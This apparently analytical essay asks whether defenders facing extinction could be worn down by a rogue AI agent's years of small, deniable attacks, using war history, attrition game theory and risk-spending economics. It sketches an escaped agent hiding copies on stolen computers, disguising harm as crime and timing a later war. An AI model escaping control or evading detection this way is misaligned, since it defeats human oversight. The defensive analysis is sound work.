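# Existential stakes and security fatigue in defence against a rogue AI

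## The dispute and the terms it uses

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that pursues its own aims outside human control and against human interests. Some accounts of the danger focus on a single decisive attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, sketches one in which an agent hacks robots, uses them to make and release biological weapons, and rebuilds industry under its own control once nobody can resist. An agent too weak for that might try an exhaustion strategy, which aims to win by draining the opponent's resources or will to continue, without defeating it in battle. The agent would use low-level harassment, meaning repeated attacks that are each too small or too unclear in origin to provoke a full response.

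Such a campaign targets the defenders, meaning the governments, companies and publics that pay for protection against the agent, together with the AI services they use. They face existential stakes, meaning a possible loss that is total and permanent, such as extinction or the lasting loss of human control. The dispute is over whether stakes this high make it impossible to wear the defenders down, or whether years of ambiguous trouble would wear them down anyway.

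### The survival argument and the fatigue argument

The survival argument starts from the size of the loss. People can later recover the money and comfort they give up for protection, but extinction is permanent. Any burden that harassment can impose is therefore smaller than the loss that defence is meant to prevent. As long as resistance noticeably lowers the probability of catastrophe, giving up is worse than continuing. Defenders can work this out and will act on it, so small attacks fail however long they continue, and may even backfire by reminding people why they accept the burden. History lends some support to this argument. Strong powers have lost long wars to weak ones, but Andrew Mack's theory of unequal interests holds that they lost because they had less at stake than their opponents, and nobody has more at stake than people facing extinction.

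Supporters of the fatigue argument can accept all of this about the value of survival and still argue that defenders respond to the danger as they perceive it. Perceived stakes are the size of the possible loss multiplied by the probability that defenders assign to it, and an agent can lower that perceived probability by keeping its attacks small and deniable. Protection also needs constant effort through changes of government, budget rounds and hundreds of incidents with mundane explanations. Defenders could let it lapse gradually without ever deciding that survival was not worth the effort.

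The two sides disagree about one premise of the survival argument, that defenders' behaviour over many years will follow the true stakes. Supporters of the argument can reasonably reply that the agent must at some point do something large to win, and that a large attack would make everyone vigilant. The other side answers that vigilance then helps only if enough of the protection is still in place.

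The dispute matters because one of the more hopeful pictures of a future with powerful AI depends on lasting effort. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published by the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argues that a well-prepared world could withstand superintelligent agents with hostile aims. Defenders would use equally capable AI services to build security before such agents appear. Drexler lists four steps: design contests between simulated attackers and defenders, early deployment of well-funded security services, surveillance of physical threats, and physical measures to stop them. The first two are preparation, but Drexler describes the last two as "ongoing", so people would have to continue to fund them and pay attention to what they find. Drexler supposes that civilisation could mobilise enormous resources for this purpose, and explicitly sets aside the "thorny, path-dependent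 questions" of human perceptions and preferences. That is reasonable in a sketch of what is technically possible, but it leaves open whether people would keep up the effort after many years without an attack.

### Capacity to pay and will to pay

Military writers have long distinguished two ways of wearing an enemy down. Antulio Echevarria, a professor at the US Army War College, defines military strategy as reducing an adversary's "physical capacity and willingness to fight" until one achieves one's aim. The definition comes from his short book, which Jordan Beavis reviewed in *Land Power Library* for the Australian Army. Attrition reduces capacity by destroying the enemy's forces faster than it can replace them, while keeping one's own losses bearable. Exhaustion wears down morale and public confidence until the enemy is less willing to fight. *Attrition and exhaustion*, a chapter by Echevarria,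 gives the Allied strategy in the Second World War as a modern example of attrition, and lists blockades, sieges, guerrilla warfare and scorched earth as forms of exhaustion. In practice the two often go together, as when a blockade depletes both supplies and morale.

Beavis notes that both methods also require patience from the side using them. An AI agent may have an advantage over a general in this respect, because it has no electorate and no conscripts who want to go home. But it has to avoid being found, and a longer campaign of harassment gives others more time to find it.

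Rough arithmetic suggests that such an agent is less likely to exhaust the defenders' capacity than their will. Suppose harassment destroys 0.2 per cent of world output every year and protection costs another 1 per cent. If output grows by 2.4 per cent a year, people are about as rich as they would otherwise have been six months earlier. Societies can bear that loss indefinitely. An agent could do far more damage, but it would then reach the alarm threshold, the level of harm or clarity at which defenders stop treating attacks as routine. This limit on the damage harassment can do is the main reason the dispute is about will.

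Capacity still matters to some extent. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which the research organisation RAND put US officials and analysts through a simulated attack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought that current capabilities would not be enough, and many pointed out that people who understand AI models work mostly in private companies. An agent might overload a few hundred specialists long before it strained a national budget. But governments can train and hire more specialists if they choose to, so a shortage that lasts ten years seems to be due more to a lack of will than to a lack of means.

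*The Strategies of Terrorism* (Kydd and Walter, 2006) lists attrition as one of five strategies that terrorist groups follow, but uses the word for a campaign that works on the enemy's will, which is closer to what Echevarria calls exhaustion. Kydd and Walter argue that groups too weak to impose their will by force can still use violence to change what their opponents believe about the group's power to inflict harm and its commitment to the cause. Violence is a costly signal, one that a weaker or less committed group would be unable or unwilling to send. An agent that disguises its attacks as crime or malfunction cannot frighten anyone into concessions this way, because nobody knows that there is an agent to concede to. Deniable harassment has to work differently, by getting defenders to stop watching or spend less, so historical cases in which open campaigns of violence won concessions are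 weaker evidence that it works than they seem.

### Four things that fatigue can mean

People who say that defenders will "get tired" may have any of four changes in mind. Each can happen without the others.

Defenders may pay less attention. An analyst who has investigated three hundred suspicious logins closes the next one after ten seconds. Her opinion of the danger and her department's budget may not have changed, but she now misses things she would once have caught. This loss of attention is part of what specialists call security fatigue, the weariness with security demands that researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found among ordinary computer users.

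Loss of belief occurs when defenders lower the probability that a dangerous agent exists or could ever do serious harm. If they value the possible loss at 100 units and lower its probability from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the perceived stakes fall from 10 units to 1, even though they value survival as much as before. This can happen without fatigue. A well-rested official who reads two hundred reports of apparent attacks, and learns that nearly all were burglary or bad software, has some reason to worry less. If the agent arranged the reports to look that way, the official is reasoning sensibly from poor evidence.

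Willingness to pay is the most that defenders would give up to lower the probability of the loss by a stated amount. In the strict sense, it falls when people who still believe in the danger as firmly as before will no longer accept the same tax or inconvenience for the same reduction in risk. Of the four changes, this is the one the survival argument most directly rules out. It is also easy to misdiagnose. Voters who stop funding a defence because they think it is useless have changed their estimate of what the money buys, and might still pay a great deal for a defence that worked.

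Lastly, defenders may lower their goal. A government that set out to remove the agent from every computer may come to accept that payment systems will occasionally fail, and aim to restore them within the hour. Spending and resolve (the willingness to keep bearing the burdens of a conflict) can hold steady or even rise. But the agent remains in place, and if it is growing stronger, living with it could be the most dangerous of the four outcomes even though it seems the most mature.

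A falling security budget alone does not show which of these has happened, and the two arguments conflict more over some of them than others. Someone could believe that people facing extinction will never lose the will to pay for security, but will still miss warnings or stop believing them.

### Conflicts between sides of comparable power

The question only arises for agents that resistance can harm, since others have no reason to care whether the defenders are tired. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper by the University of Hong Kong philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies theories of war to AI systems with three features: goals that conflict with human goals, the ability to reason strategically about an opponent, and roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little risk. Strategic models are of little interest for much stronger ones, because the stronger side loses less in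 a conflict as the gap in power grows. Such models don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, for example.

The model Goldstein uses helps to show where exhausting an opponent might help. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys a share *d* of the pot, and side A wins the rest with probability *p*, so war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These add up to 1 − *d*, less than the whole pot, so there is always some division that both would prefer to fighting, provided they agree about *p* and trust each other to keep the bargain. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, war is worth 0.4 to each side, and any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is at least as good for both as war.

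When the model includes time, exhausting the defenders suits an agent that would probably lose now but could plausibly win later. If an agent would win an open war today with probability 0.3, and war again destroys a fifth of the pot, war is worth 0.24 to it. If some years of harassment would wear down the defence and raise its chances to 0.6, a later war would be worth 0.48. Assuming it gets nothing if defenders catch it first, the agent should wait whenever its chance of staying hidden is better than one half. For an agent with a 95 per cent chance of winning today, war is already worth 0.76 and can never be worth more than 0.80, so it should wait only if it is more than 95 per cent sure of escaping detection.

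It is uncertain how many agents would fit that description, and for how long. Goldstein calls the range of comparable power a wide middle, but also expects AI capabilities to grow quickly, sometimes in sudden jumps, so an agent might cross the middle in months. However, the relevant measure is the gap between the two sides. Drexler distinguishes abilities that are enormous by present standards from "superpowers", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. An agent could be far cleverer than any human being and still face defenders of comparable power, if they have AI services as good as its own and keep them running. The conflict could then stay in the middle range for many years, and fatigue matters most in that case.

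### A scenario of small incidents

In one hypothetical scenario, an AI agent has escaped from a company's servers and runs as many copies on rented and stolen computers. It is too weak to win an open fight, but about once a week, for years, it does some harm somewhere. A payment network fails for an afternoon, or a cryptocurrency exchange loses a few million dollars. A water company shuts a plant for a day because of a convincing but false report of contamination. Thieves, hoaxers and faulty software cause many more such incidents, so most of what the agent does could be mistaken for crime or malfunction. Investigators find a few cases that fit neither explanation well, but they cannot prove what links the cases.

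A rogue AI could rely on familiar kinds of attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that an unleashed AI could copy the methods of North Korea, which has taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a rogue AI as a new class of threat actor, outside the range of human enemies that defence planners traditionally prepare for. The scenario also does not depend on a single AI directing everything. Goldstein allows for guerrilla warfare by AI systems that coordinate poorly with one another but still disrupt a government.

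RAND's exercises give some idea of how much doubt about an attack's origin would matter. Smith and colleagues ran the same two-hour game four times, with participants playing the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to head off a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They also found some measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. The game was much easier for its players than the scenario above would be, because the attack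 was too large to ignore and they learned for certain within a week of game time that AI agents were behind it.

Officials also have trouble deciding when a run of attacks has become an emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in which senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional AI model. One of the questions that dominated discussion was when such attacks stop being a routine operational problem and become a national crisis. Without triggers agreed in advance, participants spent time debating this question that they could have spent responding to the attacks. They were fifteen to twenty senior people in a room with only the crisis to discuss, whereas officials in the rogue-AI scenario would face the same question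 a little at a time, every week for several years, alongside all their other work.

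## Why survival stakes are said to defeat attrition

The survival argument has five premises, and its conclusion follows only if all of them are true.

1. If the defenders stop resisting, they lose everything, and the loss is permanent.
2. That loss is worse than any cost of continuing to resist. ("How large a price survival justifies" examines this premise.)
3. The defenders know what they stand to lose. ("How ambiguous harassment hides what is at stake" examines it.)
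4. Their institutions act on that knowledge, year after year. (The sections on fatigue, on Ukraine, on states that relaxed too soon and on the AI incidents of 2026 supply the evidence.)
5. They can afford to continue.

An opponent that can only inflict losses would then never make the defenders give up. The least disputed premise is that the defenders can bear these losses, since small attacks do little damage relative to a rich society's resources.

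The comparison between the loss and the cost also assumes that resistance does some good. If the defenders value the total loss at *L*, and a year of protection costs *C* and lowers the probability of the loss by *q*, the protection is worthwhile when *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is enormous, even a small *q* is enough, and the economist Charles Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that a 1 per cent risk justifies economically large action. But if *q* is zero, the protection is not worthwhile, however large *L* is.

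The first premise is less secure than it sounds, because defenders under harassment rarely face a single choice between resisting and quitting. They make smaller decisions, such as whether to investigate one fraud or renew one monitoring contract. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a choice of this kind. If a misaligned AI steals zinc from humans, they can accept the harm, or they can pay to take the zinc back and punish the AI. They will punish it only if the harm is greater than the cost of punishment, so the AI can safely commit thefts too small to justify that cost.

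That falls far short of spending without limit, but each theft may matter more than it seems to. Suppose that a theft does its victims 1 unit of harm, and that tracing and punishing it would cost 3 units, so that each theft, judged on its own, is worth ignoring. If each success also adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the probability of a catastrophe that people count as a loss of 100,000 units, it does another 10 units of expected harm, and punishment becomes worthwhile. Supporters of the survival argument can therefore say that defenders should set a policy for the whole campaign instead of judging each incident separately. They would be right, but defenders can apply such a policy only if someone notices that the incidents belong to one campaign.

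### What writers on AI have claimed

Nobody writing about AI seems to have stated the survival argument in full. Nate Soares comes closest. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a book together on the dangers of superintelligence, want an international treaty to stop work that could produce it. Soares told The Spectator that if diplomacy fails, states should be prepared to bomb data centres as a last resort, even those of a rogue state with nuclear weapons, "because otherwise you die". His claim is about how much prevention is worth to people already convinced of the danger. It leaves open whether they would keep up a defence for twenty years against an agent still too weak to kill them.

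Other writers take the losses from fighting a rogue AI into account. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers how governments could respond to a rogue AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. Even then, Vermeer examines the risks and trade-offs of each option, including a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a shutdown of the global internet. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a bargaining model in which greater losses from conflict reduce what humans receive if they reach no agreement with an AI. In a model like this, those losses affect the terms that humans will accept, whereas the survival argument implies that the losses should hardly matter.

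The stronger claim, that people with survival at stake will outlast an opponent who has less to lose, comes from the study of war.

### Andrew Mack's theory and the reversal of roles

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) tried to explain how France lost Indochina and Algeria, and the United States lost Vietnam, to opponents with far weaker armed forces. The insurgents could not invade France or America, so they could not destroy the larger power's capacity to fight. They won by wearing down its political ability to continue. Even at the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up less than a quarter of one per cent of the US population. The United States could have sent many more, but domestic politics prevented it.

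Mack traces this to what each side had at stake. The war was total for the insurgents, who faced occupation by a foreign power, but limited for the foreign power, whose own survival was never in question. A government fighting a limited war has to compete for money and people with everyone who wants them for something else, and arguments over "guns or butter" are inevitable. In a total war, Mack writes, "guns would get automatic priority".

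The Algerian war illustrates this difference. When the rebellion began in 1954, the French interior minister, François Mitterrand, ruled out any negotiation. France eventually deployed 400,000 men, and its army destroyed the rebels' network in the city of Algiers. Yet within seven and a half years, Charles de Gaulle had granted all the rebels' original demands, with the support of most French voters. Mack thinks opposition in France arose mainly from the burden the war placed on the French themselves. People accept higher taxes and conscription as necessary when an enemy directly threatens their country, but Algeria posed no such threat to France.

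In Mack's wars, the militarily weaker side had everything at stake, and its resolve made up for its lack of strength. The survival argument holds that in a conflict with a rogue AI agent of the kind described earlier, the defenders should have both strength and resolve, because they would begin with most of the world's money, weapons and computers and would also have everything at stake. Like the insurgents, the agent would be trying to wear down its opponent. But France could withdraw its army from Algeria and carry on much as before, and humanity would have no such option.

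The reversal is less clear-cut than this suggests, because the agent's survival may be at stake too. Defenders who found it would presumably delete every copy. Mack puts wars in which both sides fight for survival, such as the two world wars, in a separate category. In such wars, internal divisions are less likely on either side and conventional strength matters more. That would still favour the defenders at first, but they could no longer count on the agent to lose interest.

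A more serious difficulty is that Mack's theory is about perceived stakes. A government may tell its citizens that vital interests are in danger, and Mack considers it "quite immaterial" whether this is true. In the long run, what counts is what opponents of the war believe and how much political support they have. He also says that a war seems limited when the enemy looks weak and poses no direct threat. An agent would look that way if it only stole some money and disrupted a few services. If the defenders saw it that way, Mack's theory would predict that they'd behave like the French in Algeria, however great the danger really was.

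Mack also doubts that an outside threat is enough to unite people. They must see it as a threat to the whole group and see resistance as a realistic alternative to surrender. In Nazi-occupied Europe, Communists often led the resistance because surrender meant extermination for them. Most other people thought surrender the more realistic choice, at least until the war turned against Germany. The Communists' behaviour supports the survival argument, since people who were sure that surrender meant death did fight. But the German occupation was obvious to everyone. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, invasion and occupation unite the insurgents and make them willing to accept heavy losses. An agent that hides behind ordinary crime would give the defenders nothing so obvious to unite against.

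### Arreguín-Toft's rival explanation

Some scholars doubt that unequal stakes decide these wars. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) makes three objections to Mack. Powerful states often act as if their survival depended on a distant war, as Britain did in South Africa when it decided that its empire was at stake. Mack's theory doesn't explain why some unequal wars end quickly while others last for years. And weak sides have won more often over time, even when the gap in power was similar, which is odd if that gap determines how much each side cares.

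Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's capacity to fight, and an indirect one targets its will. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the strong side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly by attacks on civilians. The strong side tends to win quickly when both sides use the same approach, because nothing offsets its advantage. When they use opposite approaches, the war drags on and the weak side tends to win.

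He tested this on 173 wars fought between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other, by a measure based on population and armed forces. The strong side won 76 per cent of the wars in which the two sides' approaches matched, and the weak side won 63 per cent of those in which they differed. Wars with matching approaches lasted 2.7 years on average, and wars with differing approaches lasted 4.9 years.

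The difference is large, but it rests on few cases. The shares of opposite-approach wars that Arreguín-Toft gives for each half-century work out to only about 22 wars in total. He had to classify each war himself, sometimes reducing several changes of strategy to one label, and he counted stalemates as defeats for the strong side. He acknowledges that such data can establish only a correlation.

If he is right, high stakes would not protect the defenders from choosing the wrong response. Low-level harassment is an indirect strategy, and defenders who answered it by hunting down and deleting individual copies of the agent would be in the kind of contest that weak sides have usually won. Harsh campaigns against guerrillas worked by destroying the refuges and civilian support they depended on, but a similar campaign against a rogue agent is an unattractive alternative. The agent's refuge is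 the computers and networks that everybody else uses, so the nearest equivalent might be the internet shutdown that Vermeer considers. Defenders may well find gentler ways to deny it computing power, which would make the analogy with guerrilla war less discouraging.

The two theories are closer than they first appear. Arreguín-Toft accepts that public opinion forced the United States out of Vietnam, but argues that such pressure builds only when victory takes longer than people expected. American leaders had come to see the war as vital to their country's credibility, and had led the public to expect a quick win. Credibility matters much less than survival, but the case shows that leaders can believe the stakes are very high and still lose public support.

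### The war of attrition as a game

Game theorists use a model called the war of attrition to ask more exactly who should outlast whom. Two players compete for one prize, and each incurs a loss for every period it stays. The first to quit gets nothing, and the other takes the prize. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the game in 1973, according to *War of attrition with implicit time cost* by Eriksson, Lindgren and Lundh. *Serious Games* (2025) suggests it as a basis for studying competition between humans and AI. Here the defenders' prize would be safety from the agent, and the agent's would be whatever it could gain once they stopped resisting.

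Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, sets out the standard solution. In what theorists call a mixed equilibrium, each side quits at a random time and neither could do better by changing its plan. The defenders will leave their decision to chance only if one more period is worth exactly what it costs them. The probability that the agent quits in that period, multiplied by the defenders' prize, must therefore equal the defenders' cost. The same reasoning applies to the agent, so that:

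*agent's quitting rate = defenders' cost per period ÷ defenders' prize*

*defenders' quitting rate = agent's cost per period ÷ agent's prize*

Suppose that the defenders' prize is 1,000, the agent's prize is 10, and each period of holding out reduces each side's payoff by 1. If neither side quits at the start, the agent then quits at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per period and the defenders at a rate of 1 in 10. The probability that the agent quits first is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.1), or about 1 per cent, so the defenders lose about 99 per cent of the time even though their prize is a hundred times larger.

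This is because each side's quitting rate depends on the other side's prize. With 1,000 to win, the defenders would stay for even a slim chance that the agent was about to leave, so they can be indifferent between staying and quitting only if the agent almost never leaves. The contest lasts about ten periods on average, which costs the defenders about 10, and their 1 per cent chance of winning 1,000 is also worth about 10. On average, they end up no better off than if they had quit on the first day.

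This is a poor forecast of what real defenders would do, and theorists don't treat it as one. Levin calls it odd that, in a milder version with prizes of 5 and 10, the side with the smaller prize wins two-thirds of the time. The game also has equilibria in which one side quits immediately because it expects the other never to quit, and the basic rules don't determine which side quits. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022) show in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* that when unequal players face payoffs that change unpredictably, this kind of quitting at a smooth random rate is no longer an equilibrium.

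### Refinements that favour the side with more at stake

Small, realistic changes to the rules, such as a time limit, make the odd result disappear. Suppose the contest ends after 100 periods, and a coin toss then decides who gets the prize if both sides are still in. A half chance of 1,000 is worth 500 to the defenders, far more than the 100 they would spend by staying to the end, so they will certainly stay. A half chance of 10 is worth only 5 to the agent, so it quits at once. A much later deadline leads to the same outcome, because both sides can foresee how the last stretch would go and reason backwards from it. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, shows that even a very distant time limit can have this effect when the sides are unsure of each other's prizes.

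Another change is to allow a small chance that each side will never quit, whatever its losses. In the basic game, a side loses nothing by threatening to stay forever if the other side is sure to leave. Betto and Thomas (2023) point out in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* that if the opponent might never yield, staying longer brings an unavoidable loss, which is enough to leave the game with a single equilibrium.

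With the same prizes and costs as before, suppose that each side has a 1 per cent chance of being the kind that never quits. Defenders who are free to quit do so at a rate of 1 in 10 per period, so after about 46 periods only the never-quitting kind would be left. An agent with a choice would not stay beyond that point. But at its own rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of leaving by then. The two can be consistent only if the agent nearly always quits at the start. Levin's formula for the probability that it does so is

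*1 − z<sub>A</sub> ÷ z<sub>D</sub><sup>r</sup>*

where *z<sub>A</sub>* and *z<sub>D</sub>* are the chances that the agent and the defenders never quit, and *r* is the defenders' ratio of cost to prize divided by the agent's. Here *r* is 0.001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.01, and the answer is about 99 per cent. The survival argument now gets the result that it needs.

The defenders win because their prize is large relative to their cost. Levin notes that doubling both a side's prize and its cost makes that side no stronger. The table keeps the defenders' prize at 1,000, their cost at 1 and the agent's prize at 10, and varies only the agent's cost.

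| Agent's cost per period | Agent's prize ÷ cost | Defenders' prize ÷ cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | Agent quits at once about 99% of the time |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither quits at once; each wins about half the time |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Defenders quit at once about 98% of the time |

An agent whose prize is a hundredth of the defenders' can therefore match them if harassment costs it a hundredth of what protection costs them. That gap is plausible for software that can copy itself and send thousands of fraudulent messages for the price of a little electricity. But the agent also risks discovery, so good detection helps the defenders even in periods when they catch nothing. If each period of harassment carries a 1 per cent chance that the defenders will find and destroy the agent, and it values its existence at 100, the risk alone is an expected loss of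 1 per period, which puts it back in the top row.

Patience matters in a similar way. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson, in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, also find conditions in which the weaker side concedes immediately. Being more impatient is one of the things that makes a side weaker, so this result would favour an agent without an electorate.

Some agents might be impossible to outlast. Levin describes a player that never quits as having negative costs, because it gains from continuing to fight. An agent that stole more than it spent would fit this description, and so might one whose training had left it unable to abandon a goal. Suppose the chance of facing such an agent is 90 per cent, with everything else as in the top row of the table. The chance that the opponent quits at the start falls from 99 per cent to about 6 per cent, and the defenders outlast it only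 about 7 per cent of the time. The defenders would have to find and shut down an agent that never quits, because resolve alone would not defeat it.

### Where the game may mislead

Even if the agent could be persuaded to quit, the true stakes might not decide who wins. In Myatt's model, each side knows its own prize but only the likely range of the other's. When the chance that a player will never quit is extremely small, or the time limit is extremely long, the side that seems weaker beforehand almost always gives up at once, even if its real prize is larger. In the extreme case, the true values make no difference to who wins. Under less extreme conditions, the weaker-looking side leaves quickly but not immediately. This suggests that defenders who care deeply about survival should also show it, since an agent that watched them cut their security budgets might conclude that it only had to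 wait.

Costs can also change during a long conflict. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) models costs that shift unpredictably and that both sides can see. Each side surrenders once conditions become bad enough for it. A larger prize should let the defenders hold out through worse conditions than the agent could, but a long enough run of expensive years might still make them surrender.

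A more basic problem is that players in these games can only stay in or quit. Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, argue that the standard models fit badly when one side is fighting for its existence and the other would survive a defeat. They propose a model closer to a tug-of-war, in which the two sides fight a series of battles. The side that makes more effort in a battle moves one step towards its goal, and the war ends when one side reaches its goal. As a side comes closer to losing, both sides try harder, and the losing side generally becomes less likely to win the next battle.

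Existential stakes could change that last part. In the final battle before defeat, defenders who would lose 1,000 have much more reason to make a large effort than an agent that would gain 10, so they should usually hold. This is perhaps the best case for the survival argument, since defenders could be careless for years and still rally when defeat is close. The model also allows a stalemate in the middle, where both sides are so far from winning that neither thinks any effort worthwhile. Defenders could safely relax there, but only because both sides in the model always know exactly how close each is to losing.

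## How large a price survival justifies

The survival argument's second premise, that total loss is worse than any cost of resisting, is hard to dispute when both are certain. Someone who will die tomorrow unless she gives up her savings will give them up. But a year of protection against a rogue AI agent only lowers the probability of catastrophe. By the rule in the previous section, the protection is worthwhile only if that reduction multiplied by the value of the loss, *L*, exceeds the cost.

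If *L* is finite, some prices are too high. For example, defenders who value survival at 1 million units should pay at most 1,000 units for a measure that lowers the risk by one in a thousand. The claim that they should pay any price follows only if *L* is infinite, and then the rule no longer helps them choose. A monitoring system that halves the danger and one that lowers it by a billionth would both be worth infinitely much. Two separate threats to survival would each justify spending the world's entire income, though people could not spend it all on both.

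People don't treat their own lives as infinitely valuable either. They drive when they could stay at home, and some take dangerous jobs for better pay.

### Pricing a small risk of death

Economists use choices like these to put a price on safety. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes the usual methods, which include asking people directly, measuring how much more employers pay for risky work, and looking at what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of about $10 million or more.

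*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same reasoning to extinction. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's income, since US output per head is about $85,000, but it protects the rest of a person's life, which may be forty years or more. If the danger falls within the next ten or twenty years, Jones suggests that spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year could be appropriate.

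That is the price of removing the whole risk, and it falls in proportion if spending removes only part of it. Removing half is worth $50,000 per person. Removing a tenth is worth $10,000, or $1,000 a year for ten years, which is a little over 1 per cent of income. Removing a hundredth is worth $100 a year over the same period. The same people, valuing their lives just as much, would pay a hundred times more for a defence that removed the whole risk than for one that removed a hundredth of it.

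A campaign of harassment might last much longer than ten years. If the agent posed a 0.1 per cent risk of death each year, removing that risk would be worth about $10,000 per person a year for as long as the danger lasted. The rule can therefore justify permanent spending, provided the protection keeps working.

One weakness of these sums is that the value of a statistical life is usually estimated from risks of around 1 in 10,000. A 1 per cent risk is a hundred times larger, and people can't pay a hundred times as much to avoid it if that exceeds their income. A realistic estimate must account for what people would give up to pay.

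### How much of national income to spend

Jones does this with a model of one representative person who divides her income between consumption and lowering a one-time risk of extinction. She should spend more until the next dollar of protection is worth no more to her than the next dollar of consumption. At that point:

*s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Here *s* is the share of income she spends on protection. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1 per cent and a low effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

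In the full calculation, Jones assumes that the danger comes after ten years, that money can remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk, and that spending one year's output would remove half of that removable risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of output a year, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, as % of output a year |
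|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| The danger comes after twenty years | 10.2 |
| People also value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5 |

These sums are several times what most countries spend on their armed forces. But in the same model, the best level of spending can be zero. Under the main assumptions, the first dollar spent on protection yields about $3 of benefit. If the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, that dollar yields about 30 cents, and the representative person should spend nothing, even though she values survival as much as before.

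Nobody knows the true figures, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including a risk between zero and 2 per cent. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. When Jones raised the upper limit on the risk to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent. These averages depend on Jones's judgement about the ranges, but they suggest that the 1 per cent of output assumed for protection at the start of the report is well within what people might sensibly pay.

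Jones also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of its output as people cut back economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. The response shows that a rich society will bear a large loss when the threat is visible. It is weaker evidence about a twenty-year defence, because the pandemic was fairly short. Jones also doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount.

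### Why more money buys less safety

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion by pricing particular measures. They consider a package that the US government could fund for ten years, including better detection of new diseases, steps to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

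World population will probably stay below 9 billion during that time, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion.

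The estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. With half that effect, the benefit would be $323 billion and the package would fail the test. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is closer to the truth, which would make the package well worth its cost. But they say that, on their cautious assumptions, a measure costing $1 trillion for a 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States to fund alone.

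Spending without limit would also achieve less than it seems to, because one defence can leave less risk for another to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10 per cent chance that it then destroys civilisation, making the overall risk 1 per cent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape would, on their own, lower that risk by half a percentage point. Early detection that halves the chance of disaster after an escape would do the same on its own. But if the laboratories are already safer, detection lowers the risk by only a quarter of a point. Defences against a rogue agent probably overlap in the same way, since a better search for its copies has less to contribute once secure data centres have kept most of them out.

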